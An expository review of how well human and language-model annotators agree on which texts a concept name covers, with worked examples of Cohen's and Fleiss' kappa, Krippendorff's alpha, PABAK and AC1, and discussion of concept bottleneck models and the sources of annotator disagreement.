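# Agreement Between Human and Language-Model Annotators on Which Texts a Concept Name Covers

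## What it means to apply a concept name to a text

Text classifiers sort documents into categories, such as positive or negative reviews and real or fake news stories. Text-analysis tools help people find patterns in large collections of posts, speeches or articles. Some systems of both kinds describe each document by a list of named concepts, such as "advocacy", "food quality" or "emotive rhetoric", so that a person can read what the system found. People used to decide whether each name applied to each document, but language models, the systems behind chatbots, now often do this instead.

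A concept name is the word or short phrase that labels a concept, with or without a definition attached. An annotator is a person or language model that decides whether the name applies to a text. A name's coverage is the set of texts that a given annotator decides it applies to, so the same name can have different coverage for different annotators. A codebook is the set of written instructions that define the concept and specify what to include and exclude.

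A codebook can consist of a single question. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) presents LLooM, a tool in which a language model reads a collection of texts, proposes concepts and then scores every text against them. From a set of political Facebook posts, LLooM produced the concept "Advocacy" and one question to go with it: "Does the text example advocate for a cause or issue?"

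Hardly anyone would hesitate to count a post as advocacy if it read "Call your senator today and demand a vote on the clean water bill" (an invented example). But a real post from the collection credits a success to "the Pennsylvania Democrats who organized, knocked doors, donated, and voted." LLooM's model counted this as advocacy and the human annotator did not. The post thanks people for political work and implies that the work was good, but it never openly argues for anything. In another post, the writer promises to make sure that Head Start, a US government programme that prepares young children from low-income families for school, "has the resources it needs". This time the human counted the post as advocacy and the model did not. Lam and colleagues suggest this may be because the model lacked the annotator's knowledge of the programme.

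Neither label on the Pennsylvania post is a mistake, because the question doesn't specify whether praise for activists counts as advocacy. The label also depends on a scoring threshold. LLooM's model writes a rationale and picks one of five answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The software converts the answer to a number between 0 and 1, then applies a threshold that the user can change. Under the strictest threshold, which Lam and colleagues used, only "strongly agree" counts as a match. An annotator who answers "agree" and another who answers "strongly agree" therefore produce opposite labels, even though they have read the post almost identically.

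### Concept bottleneck models for text

In LLooM the labels feed a chart that an analyst explores. In a concept bottleneck model they determine the output. Such a model scores each text on each named concept, and a simple layer then predicts the final label from the scores alone. If $s(t, c_i)$ is the score of text $t$ on concept $c_i$, a linear layer computes

$$\hat{y}(t) = b + \sum_i w_i \, s(t, c_i)$$

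where training sets the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$. The final layer has no other access to the text, hence "bottleneck". The weights show how much each concept matters across the whole dataset, and the scores show why one particular text got its prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design for images in 2020, with experts writing the concepts by hand.

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, carried it over to text. In their Text Bottleneck Model, GPT-4 both invents the concepts and applies them. It writes each concept as a record with six parts, which together make up a small codebook. Their worked example comes from product reviews:

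| Part of the record | Content for "Build Quality" |
|---|---|
| Name | Build Quality |
| Description | Craftsmanship, durability and construction, including materials and design |
| Question | What does the review say about the product's build quality? |
| Possible responses | Positive, negative, uncertain, not applicable |
| Response guide | Positive: sturdy, well made. Negative: flimsy, cheap materials. Uncertain: vague, or both good and bad. Not applicable: no mention at all |
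| Score mapping | Positive +1, negative −1, uncertain 0, not applicable 0 |

This codebook is much fuller than LLooM's single question, but it still leaves some decisions to the annotator. In the variant of this record that Ludan and colleagues put in their GPT-4 prompt, a review that never mentions build quality fits both "uncertain" and "not applicable", and an annotator can defend either. Both responses score 0, so the score doesn't show which one the annotator chose. A review that praises the materials and condemns the design also scores 0, even though it discusses build quality.

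Training starts with no concepts. Suppose the model has since acquired "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality" for restaurant reviews. A three-star review that praises both but criticizes the short menu scores +1 on each. A five-star review that praises everything gets the same scores, so the linear layer cannot separate the two. The program looks for texts like these, with similar scores and large prediction errors, and puts them into a prompt along with a description of the dataset and the existing concepts. GPT-4 writes a new record, here "Menu Variety". A second prompt fixes ambiguous questions and broken formatting. The program then refits the linear layer and keeps the new concept only if predictions on a sample of 100 training texts improve by more than a set margin. It runs this cycle 30 times.

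To score a text, GPT-4 receives the text and the record, picks out relevant snippets, reasons about them and chooses a response, which the mapping turns into a number. If the software cannot read the response, the score is 0.

The margin rewards better prediction of the star rating, but nothing in the loop tests whether a person would apply "Menu Variety" to the same reviews as GPT-4 does. Ludan and colleagues checked that afterwards by recruiting 98 students from a graduate AI class to answer the concept questions for extra credit. The texts came from one dataset of restaurant reviews and another of real and fake news stories.

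| Agreement between GPT-4 and the students | Restaurant reviews | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores, median concept | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| Correlation of scores, mean | 0.759 | 0.305 |
| Exact match of responses, median concept | 0.893 | 0.549 |
| Exact match of responses, mean | 0.824 | 0.571 |

Ludan and colleagues attribute most of this large gap to concepts that are hard to measure, such as "Fact Checking", which GPT-4 had to judge without any outside source. Where the students reached no clear majority, the human label became "uncertain", so a text that split the students gets the same label as one they all found uncertain. This makes both columns harder to interpret.

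These figures are dated, since they describe GPT-4 as it was in June 2023. Most of the models behind them also learned from only 250 texts. Later designs tried to reduce the cost. *ClinStructor* (2025), which works on clinical notes, extracts all its features in one step instead of cycling through the data. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lists a family of successors, many of which still depend on a fixed set of concepts or on concepts that a language model proposes.

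### Where the labels come from

Human annotators are the oldest source of concept labels. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the restaurant dataset that the Text Bottleneck Model used. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts, and five workers labelled each text for food, service, ambiance and noise as positive, negative or unknown. In the paper's toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", food and ambiance are positive, service is negative and noise is unknown. Few projects can pay for five readers per text. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), two master's students labelled 200 film reviews, and a third person settled disagreements. This kind of procedure produces one label per text, which doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed.

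A prompted language model is far cheaper. Tan and colleagues also had ChatGPT label the texts that people had labelled, giving it three worked examples and the concept name without a definition. On restaurant reviews, it matched the human label for 78.7% of texts on "Service" and 69.2% on "Ambiance". On film reviews, it matched 73.0% on "Acting" and only 60.5% on "Emotional Arousal". These percentages can overstate agreement when one label is very common. For "Noise", the match was 77.7%, but 78.7% of the human labels were "unknown", so an annotator who always answered "unknown" would have done slightly better.

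Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, went further in dispensing with the codebook. Their hate speech classifier uses single adjectives as concepts, and a language model scores how well each adjective fits a comment. They argue that adjectives are easy for people to understand and verify. The words do seem easy to understand, but two readers who both know what "rude" means may still disagree about whether a comment is rude, and the adjective alone doesn't help them settle it.

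Measured agreement also depends on how people check the model's labels. For *CURE* (2025), seven people rated ten of GPT-4o's concept labels from each of two review datasets. The mean rating for accuracy was 4.31 out of 5 on Yelp and 3.81 on IMDB. This is a weaker test than the one the students took, since a rater who sees the model's answer only has to find it plausible. The choice of texts also affects agreement. In *What are They Thinking?* (2026), four people labelled several hundred texts each for "ambition" and "envy" from written definitions, and could mark a text "borderline". The researchers then kept only the texts with confident labels. A language model was 92% accurate on these for both concepts, which is a good result but covers only the easier cases. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for ignoring uncertainty in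 the model's labels, and its own method estimates that uncertainty and uses it in training.

A third source involves no judgement about individual texts at all. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, use a sentence-embedding model, which turns any piece of text into a list of numbers such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of text $x$ on concept $c_i$ is the dot product of the two lists:

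$$S_i(x) = E(c_i) \cdot E(x)$$

ChatGPT generated the concepts separately for each class, so every concept belongs to a class. An automatic correction then keeps a score if it is positive and the concept belongs to the same class as the text, and sets it to 0 otherwise. A smaller network learns to reproduce the corrected scores. Scoring a dataset of 560,000 texts took about 1.6 hours, while a language model needed more than eight hours to label 1,000 texts.

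The correction also raised accuracy on Yelp reviews, from 93.1% to 98.1%. But it uses the class label and not the text. For example, "Overpriced" is associated with negative reviews, so the correction sets it to 0 for every positive review, even one in which a customer who loved the meal complained about the price. Because the corrected training scores already contain information about the class label, higher accuracy is expected and is poor evidence that the scores follow the meaning of the concept name.

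Sun and colleagues collected human ratings of how well each concept name fitted the texts that activated it most. Their method averaged 4.12 out of 5, against 2.75 for a version that used language-model labels. These ratings concern the strongest examples for each concept, which are unlikely to include borderline texts. Even there, the fit can be odd. One of the top film-review sentences for "Clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint about a comedy that relies on "knees in the crotch, elbows in the face", which is about humour but not the clever or unexpected kind.

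A method can also skip concept labels. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects its concepts from a pool of features that an algorithm found without supervision. A reader still has to attach a meaning to each feature, though, which again raises the question of which texts that meaning covers.

### Why the reader has to share the annotator's understanding

Swapping the names "Overpriced" and "Slow service" in a trained concept bottleneck model changes none of its predictions, because the model computes them only from the concept scores. The names are there for readers, who can learn from them only if they would apply them to roughly the same texts as the annotator did. Otherwise, readers will take the explanation to be about something other than what the annotator scored, and this mismatch won't show up in any measure of the classifier's accuracy.

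People also act on concept names. Sun and colleagues describe a user who deletes "Overpriced" from a model of restaurant reviews, reasoning that standards of price vary between people and places. After the deletion, 2,726 test reviews moved from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of them (79%) strongly implied "overpriced", which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that the deletion worked. That is reasonable, but the other 564 reviews contained no clear complaint about price, by the second model's judgment, so the deletion may have removed slightly more than the user intended.

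### Reliability and validity

Agreement between annotators is evidence of reliability, meaning that different annotators, or one annotator on different days, give the same labels. Researchers usually report agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. Validity is a different property, meaning that the labels capture the concept the researcher intended.

A rule can be perfectly reliable and still apply a concept name to the wrong texts. Suppose a rule labels a text "Advocacy" if it contains at least one of the words "support", "demand" and "fight". Any two people or computers that apply the rule correctly will agree on every text. But the rule accepts "Tech support kept me on hold for an hour" and rejects the promise to find resources for Head Start.

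Human annotators can behave like the counting rule without noticing. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) notes that a team can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception. In its example from education, annotators may agree closely about which students are engaged, but a system built on their labels will still miss quiet engagement. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about coders who consistently agree on the wrong thing.

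It is more tempting to confuse reproducibility with validity when the annotator is a language model, because repeating the annotation takes so little effort. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) reports five independent passes by a model over the same material. Matching passes would show that the procedure is stable, but counting words is stable too. The paper gives the example of a prompt about whether a text mentions AI safety. A model might answer it identically every time, and the answers would still be a poor measure of how worried the text's author is.

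Testing validity requires comparing the labels with the concept itself. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends several checks, including one for content validity, which is whether the labels capture the whole substance of the concept. For "Advocacy", this means deciding whether the concept includes thanking campaigners or promising money to a programme. Even if all the annotators say it does not, someone still has to check whether that answer matches the intended meaning of the name.

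## Measuring agreement with kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of texts on which two annotators give the same label. It can be high even when one annotator never reads the texts and, for example, answers "unknown" to every question about noise in restaurant reviews. Statisticians have therefore proposed coefficients that subtract the agreement expected by chance. They define chance in different ways, and for concepts that apply to few texts, the choice of definition can turn a mediocre result into an excellent one.

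### Two annotators, one concept

Suppose two annotators decide, for each of 100 texts, whether a concept name covers it. Here are two invented cases:

| | Balanced concept | Rare concept |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes ($a$) | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first says yes ($b$) | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second says yes ($c$) | 10 | 5 |
| Both say no ($d$) | 40 | 85 |

With $N$ texts in total, raw agreement is

$$P_o = \frac{a+d}{N}$$

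which gives 0.80 for the balanced concept and 0.90 for the rare one.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, from 1960, compares $P_o$ with $P_e$, the agreement the two would reach if each kept their own rate of saying yes but paid no attention to the texts. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of texts to which the first and second annotator say yes,

$$P_e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

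With more than two labels, $P_e$ is the sum of the products of the two annotators' rates for each label. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, interpret the fraction as the agreement found beyond chance divided by the maximum attainable beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance level and negative for agreement below chance. The annotator who always answers "unknown" gets a kappa of exactly 0.

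In the balanced case, each annotator says yes to half the texts, so $P_e = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50$ and $\kappa = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60$. In the rare case, each says yes to 10 texts, so $P_e = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82$ and $\kappa = 0.08/0.18 = 0.44$, which is lower than in the balanced case even though raw agreement is higher.

### More annotators, missing labels and ordered answers

Joseph Fleiss extended the idea in 1971 to panels in which every text gets the same number of labels. Let $m$ be that number and $n_{ik}$ the number of annotators who gave text $i$ the label $k$. Agreement on one text is the share of annotator pairs that match:

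$$P_i = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)$$

If three people out of five say yes, four of the ten pairs match and $P_i = 0.4$. Fleiss' kappa takes the mean of $P_i$ over all texts, $\bar{P}$, and estimates chance from $p_k$, the share of all labels, from all annotators together, that are $k$:

$$\kappa_F = \frac{\bar{P} - \sum_k p_k^2}{1 - \sum_k p_k^2}$$

The name is a historical accident, since with two annotators the formula gives Scott's pi, an older coefficient, rather than Cohen's kappa. The two are equal when both annotators say yes equally often, as in the tables above. Otherwise Cohen's kappa is higher, because it calculates chance agreement from each annotator's separate rate, which gives a lower estimate than pooling the rates. The gap is usually small. In a worked table of 100 items in AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, one rater uses the first category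 55 times and the other 40 times, and kappa is 0.51 against 0.50 for pi. Artstein and Poesio still prefer the pooled version for measuring reliability. They seem right for concept names, because annotators who say yes at very different rates disagree about what the name covers.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c \sum_k o_{ck}\,\delta_{ck}^2, \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c \sum_k n_c n_k\,\delta_{ck}^2$$

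$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The procedure in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is to list every ordered pair of labels that different annotators gave to the same text. A text with $m_u$ labels has its pairs divided by $m_u - 1$, so that each label counts once. Then $o_{ck}$ is the total for label $c$ paired with label $k$, $n_c$ and $n_k$ are the numbers of times $c$ and $k$ occur, $n$ is the number of labels that have a partner, and $\delta_{ck}^2$ is the penalty for a mismatch between $c$ and $k$. For unordered labels the penalty is 1 for any mismatch and 0 for a match. With two annotators and yes-or-no labels, everything reduces to

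$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0 n_1}$$

where 0 stands for no and 1 for yes. The balanced case has 20 split texts and 100 labels of each kind, so $\alpha = 1 - 199 \times 20/(100 \times 100) = 0.602$. The rare case has 10 split texts, 180 noes and 20 yeses, so $\alpha = 1 - 199 \times 10/(180 \times 20) = 0.447$.

These alpha values are close to the kappas. Alpha pools the annotators' labels, and Artstein and Poesio show that it approaches Scott's pi as the number of texts grows. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement measures for language data, is therefore slightly wrong to equate alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every text.

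Alpha is most useful when the data have gaps. It can use any text with at least two labels, whereas Fleiss' kappa needs a full set of labels for each text. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, deleted half the labels at random from three sets of simulated data. The bias in alpha stayed below 1%, while Fleiss' kappa was off by more than 20% in all three. But annotators rarely skip texts at random, and if they skip the hard ones, every coefficient will be too high.

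Alpha can also take account of order. On LLooM's scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", a neighbouring answer is a much smaller disagreement than the opposite one. For evenly spaced scores the penalty can be $(c-k)^2$. For ranks, Krippendorff uses the number of labels that lie between the two:

$$\delta_{ck}^2 = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c + n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

where $g$ runs over the ranks from $c$ to $k$. In Krippendorff's example of four observers and 12 units, alpha is 0.743 if the values are mere names, 0.815 if they are ranks and 0.849 if they are evenly spaced, because most of the mismatches are between neighbouring values. A figure for ordered answers therefore means little unless the researcher also states the penalty.

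| Coefficient | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or the average over pairs | Drop the text | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Drop the text | Only in a weighted version |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, equally many per text | Drop the text | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Keeps texts with at least two labels | Yes |

Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure of reliability for coded data. It is the sensible default for a project with several annotators and some missing labels.

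### Why kappa is low for a rare concept

In the rare case the two annotators gave 20 yes labels between them, and the other annotator matched only 10. In the balanced case they matched 80 out of 100. This share is called positive agreement, and negative agreement is the same thing for noes:

$$P_{pos} = \frac{2a}{2a+b+c}, \qquad P_{neg} = \frac{2d}{2d+b+c}$$

The rare concept has a positive agreement of 0.50 and a negative agreement of 0.94. When both annotators say yes equally often, a formula in Artstein and Poesio's survey simplifies to $\kappa = P_{pos} + P_{neg} - 1$, which gives 0.44 for the rare concept and 0.60 for the balanced one. Since negative agreement is close to 1 for any rare concept, kappa mostly reflects how well the annotators agree on the few texts they think the name covers. Artstein and Poesio consider this appropriate, because two people can both say no to many texts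 without distinguishing between any of them.

Many researchers nevertheless call it the "kappa paradox", and their complaint has merit. If two annotators each correctly label 90% of the texts a concept covers and 90% of those it doesn't, and their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of texts at any prevalence. Their kappa is 0.64 when the concept applies to half the texts but only 0.39 when it applies to one in ten, although their skill is the same. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots curves for such annotators and finds the effect clearly visible once prevalence passes 60%.

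One defense of kappa is that the labels really are worse in the second situation. At a true prevalence of 10%, each annotator correctly says yes to 9% of all the texts and wrongly says yes to another 9%, so half of the texts they label yes don't belong under the name. The low kappa is more useful to a reader deciding whether to trust a yes, although it's fair to criticize kappa as a measure of the annotators' skill.

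Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, had this problem with real labels. They had four language models decide which of nine codes, such as "potential exploit is mentioned", applied to people's comments on vulnerable software. Accuracy was above 75%, but fell to about half that after correction for chance. As they point out, a useful code usually doesn't apply to a random comment, so "no" is a good guess.

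### Alternatives to kappa

One proposed remedy is prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at one half for yes-or-no labels:

$$\text{PABAK} = 2P_o - 1$$

Another is AC1, which the statistician Kilem Gwet designed. AC1 keeps the form of kappa but uses a different chance term. If $\pi$ is the average of the two annotators' yes rates,

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{P_o - 2\pi(1-\pi)}{1 - 2\pi(1-\pi)}$$

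The table adds a third case, in which each annotator says yes to 10 texts picked at random. On average, both say yes to one text and both say no to 81.

| | Balanced | Rare | Rare, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Positive agreement | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Negative agreement | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.90 |

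PABAK is easy to compute and avoids the paradox, but it only rescales raw agreement, so it adds no information. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares AI findings on chest X-rays with radiologists' findings, objects that PABAK removes informative prevalence effects and assumes that every condition is present in half the patients. In that study, fractures had the lowest kappa, while pneumonia had the lowest PABAK and AC1. A team deciding which concept definition to repair first would therefore get a different answer from kappa than from the other two. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape* recommends using PABAK in addition to kappa but not instead of it, and no stronger recommendation seems justified.

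Gwet's argument for AC1 is that kappa's chance term is a probability of agreement only if the annotators label independently, and two people who have read the same text don't. In Gwet's model, annotators are certain about some texts and guess on the others, choosing either label with equal probability. Chance agreement is then half the probability that at least one of them is guessing, and Gwet approximates the probability of guessing as $4\pi(1-\pi)$. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, helped make the coefficient popular.

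The weak step is the approximation, which treats a lopsided split of labels as a sign that nobody is guessing. As a result, two annotators who label at random get 0.78 in the table. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show that $2\pi(1-\pi)$ is the probability that independent annotators *disagree*. In their strongest example against AC1, two raters each say yes to 90% of cases and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at that rate. AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. James lists AC1 as having low sensitivity to imbalance and mentions that some recent studies report it alongside kappa. AC1 does change less than kappa, but in the opposite direction. At 80% raw agreement, both coefficients are 0.60 when the raters say yes half the time. Raising the yes rate to 90% increases AC1 by 0.16 and lowers kappa by 0.71.

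Positive and negative agreement show separately how well annotators agree on the texts a concept covers and on the texts it doesn't. They avoid the argument over how to correct for chance, but only by not correcting for it. If two annotators each apply a concept to a random 90% of texts, their positive agreement will be about 0.90. Reporting all four counts from the two-by-two table for each concept is better still, since readers can then compute any coefficient they like.

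### One coefficient per concept

A concept bottleneck model may use dozens of names, and computing a single kappa over all the decisions about them can overstate agreement. Suppose a vocabulary has two names, "Food Quality", which fits 90% of restaurant reviews, and "Live Music", which fits 10%. Two annotators independently label 100 reviews at random, saying yes at those rates. On average, their kappa on each concept is 0. In the pooled list of 200 decisions, they both say yes on 82, both say no on 82, and disagree on 36. Raw agreement is 0.82, each says yes half the time, and kappa is 0.64. The pooled kappa is above 0 only because both annotators say yes more often to food than to music.

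Krippendorff designed alpha to evaluate one variable at a time, and each concept name is a variable. Some pooled coefficients avoid this problem. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* proposes one that sums $P_o - P_e$ and $1 - P_e$ separately across categories before dividing, which gives 0 in the example. The result is still an average in which rare concepts have little weight. For the balanced and rare cases together, it is $(0.30 + 0.08)/(0.50 + 0.18) = 0.56$, close to the balanced concept's 0.60. The paper advises checking the kappa of each category.

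An average across codes also doesn't show which ones improved. When Camporese and colleagues added descriptions of the codes to their prompts, agreement improved markedly, but not for every code.

### How much 100 texts can tell

A kappa of 0.44 from one sample of 100 texts might have been 0.3 or 0.6 with a different 100. The bootstrap estimates this spread by treating the sample as a stand-in for the whole collection:

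1. Draw 100 texts from the sample at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Keep all the labels of each text together.
2. Recompute the whole coefficient, including its chance term.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times and sort the results.
4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval.

This gives an interval from roughly 0.44 to 0.75 for the balanced concept and from about 0.1 to 0.7 for the rare one. The second interval is so wide that it is almost uninformative, because only 15 of the rare concept's 100 texts received a yes from any annotator and the coefficient depends heavily on how many of those 15 appear in each draw.

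Zapf and colleagues tested the method in 81 simulated scenarios and found that the intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, with the best results at 200 texts. The textbook formula for the standard error of Fleiss' kappa, however, produced intervals that missed the true value too often even with 1,000 items. Gwet, in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, argues that the formula was never valid for this purpose. Krippendorff's own bootstrap draws separate pairs of labels instead of whole texts and keeps expected disagreement fixed. In simulations with 100 items, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Researchers should therefore check which procedure their software uses. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* (Hughes, 2021) computes alpha with bootstrap intervals and accepts missing labels and any number of annotators.

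Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found in *ALTRA-TEST* that about 100 items often suffice for their test of whether a model can replace a human annotator. Estimating agreement on a single rare concept takes more. Artstein and Poesio report Krippendorff's guidance that each category should occur often enough to yield at least five agreements by chance. At a prevalence of 10%, two annotators would both say yes by chance on one text in 100, so the sample would need 500 texts. At 5%, it would need 2,000.

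The interval also reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of texts, not how agreement might change with a different pair of annotators. This is one reason Krippendorff asks for at least three annotators, who work independently and follow instructions that stay fixed throughout.

### Letting a model choose the texts

Few projects can pay people to label 2,000 texts for one concept. One shortcut is to have a model label the whole collection and a person check equal numbers of its yeses and noes, but this can change kappa a great deal. Suppose a model labels 100 of 1,000 texts yes. A human would label 90 of those yes, along with 90 of the 900 that the model labeled no.

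| | Whole collection | 50 model yeses and 50 model noes |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 90 | 45 |
| Only the model says yes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the human says yes | 90 | 5 |
| Both say no | 810 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.80 |

The model finds 45 of the 50 texts that the human puts under the name in the sample, but only half of such texts in the whole collection. The sample was selected using the model's labels, so it underrepresents the texts the model labeled "no", which include all the ones it missed.

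The distortion can also lower the model's scores. If the second annotator in the rare case is a model, sampling equal numbers of its yes and no labels lowers raw agreement from 0.90 to about 0.72 and happens to leave kappa at 0.44. If the researcher checks only texts that the model labelled yes, kappa is 0 even when the person accepts 95% of them, because the model's label never varies.

The AgreeStat chapter stresses that a true kappa exists only for a defined population, which researchers should choose at the start. Here the population is the collection, and weighting the sample can recover its counts. Each sampled yes represents two texts and each sampled no represents 18. Multiplying the sample counts by these weights reproduces the first column exactly. But five missed texts in the sample represent 90 in the collection, so the confidence interval will be wide. The bootstrap has to resample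 the yeses and noes separately and apply the weights each time.

### What counts as good agreement

The best-known scale comes from a 1977 paper on categorical data by Richard Landis and Gary Koch:

| Kappa | Description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | Poor |
| 0.00–0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect |

*Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary. They still offered them as a useful guideline. Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter and come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and media. In 1980 he suggested relying on variables with an alpha above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Jean Carletta brought these numbers into computational linguistics in 1996,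 and researchers there have aimed for them ever since. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff had proposed the lower limit very cautiously, and by 2004 was calling even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

The rare concept's 0.44 is therefore "moderate" on one scale and unusable on the other, and its interval spans four of the six bands. Zapf and colleagues recommend that a researcher who wants to claim substantial agreement show that the interval's lower limit is above 0.6. Neither concept meets that standard. Vach and Gerke add that the Landis and Koch labels should be applied only to kappa, because AC1 is usually higher. With AC1, agreement on the same rare concept would be labeled "almost perfect".

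No experiment established any of these limits. Kappa also depends on prevalence, so a fixed limit is harder to meet for a rare concept than for a common one. James advises reporting intervals, prevalence and examples of ambiguous texts alongside the coefficient. James also cites a proposal to replace universal limits with benchmarks from repeated annotation of the same data.

The right limit also depends on how the labels will be used. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Carletta in which a program learned well from very unreliable labels as long as the disagreements were random. It did worse with labels that had high agreement but patterned disagreements, because it could learn the pattern too. An annotator who consistently labels thanks to campaigners as "Advocacy" might barely lower alpha, but a classifier trained on those labels could learn to do the same.

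## Why people disagree about what a concept covers

A kappa of 0.4 shows how far two annotators agree beyond chance, but not why they disagree. The reason matters because a better codebook can settle some disagreements but not others.

Two annotators applying the name "Advocacy" have a criteria difference if they decide by different features. For example, one may count every post that argues for an opinion, while the other counts only posts that ask the reader to do something. They have a threshold difference if they use the same feature but require different amounts of it. For example, both may look for a request to act, but one accepts a hint and the other wants an open demand.

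Annotators sometimes disagree because the text is ambiguous. "Great, another march downtown" (an invented example) could be sincere or sarcastic, and no definition of advocacy will settle which. In other cases the annotator lacks a fact. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a post containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Whether the post is hate speech depends on who wrote it. Other disagreements arise because some annotators are careless. The annotation researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* put most errors down to tiredness or to shortcuts such as judging a text by its keywords.

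Published lists of the causes of disagreement differ. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes one that includes sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, where "subjectivity" can cover differences in both criteria and threshold without distinguishing them. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) more coarsely separates systematic disagreement, which comes from stable habits or an unclear codebook, from random disagreement, which comes from passing inattention. Annotators can lose pay when the two are confused. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites research on managers who treated all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of workers, although disagreement on that scale was more likely due to unclear instructions or texts with too little information.

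### Hiking, darts and the word "sports"

Psychologists have separated criteria from thresholds using much simpler material than political posts. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) gave 250 first-year psychology students eight category names, each with a list of 24 items, and the students marked each item as a member or non-member of the category. The categories were fish, insects, furniture, tools, fruits, vegetables, sciences and sports. Each list mixed clear members, clear non-members and borderline cases.

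Suppose everyone thinks a sport has to be physically demanding. Hiking is more demanding than darts, so a strict student rejects both, a moderate one accepts only hiking, and a lenient one accepts both. Nobody accepts darts but rejects hiking. If the 24 activities are ordered from least to most demanding, every student's answers form a run of noes followed by a run of yeses, and students differ only in where they switch. Statisticians call this a Guttman structure.

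Now suppose some students care more about rules and competition. Darts has more of both, so they may accept darts but reject hiking. Changing the threshold for physical effort cannot produce that answer. If many students give it, they are probably using different criteria. Verheyen and Storms call threshold differences "vagueness" and criteria differences "ambiguity". The second term is a little unfortunate because most writers on annotation use it for unclear texts or instructions.

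### The mixture model

Real answers are noisy, and nobody knows beforehand which students use which criteria. Verheyen and Storms therefore fitted a mixture model, which treats the students as a mix of hidden groups and infers the groups from the answers alone. The probability that student $c$, who belongs to group $g$, accepts item $i$ is

$$\Pr(Y_{ci}=1)=\frac{e^{\alpha_g(\beta_{gi}-\theta_c)}}{1+e^{\alpha_g(\beta_{gi}-\theta_c)}}$$

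Here $\beta_{gi}$ is the item's position on the group's scale, which is higher the better the item meets the group's criteria. The student's threshold is $\theta_c$, and stricter students have higher thresholds. The positive number $\alpha_g$ sets how steeply the probability rises as items pass the threshold. When an item is exactly at the threshold, the probability is 0.5 and the decision "can go either way" (Verheyen and Storms, *Qualitative and Quantitative Individual Differences in Semantic Categorization*).

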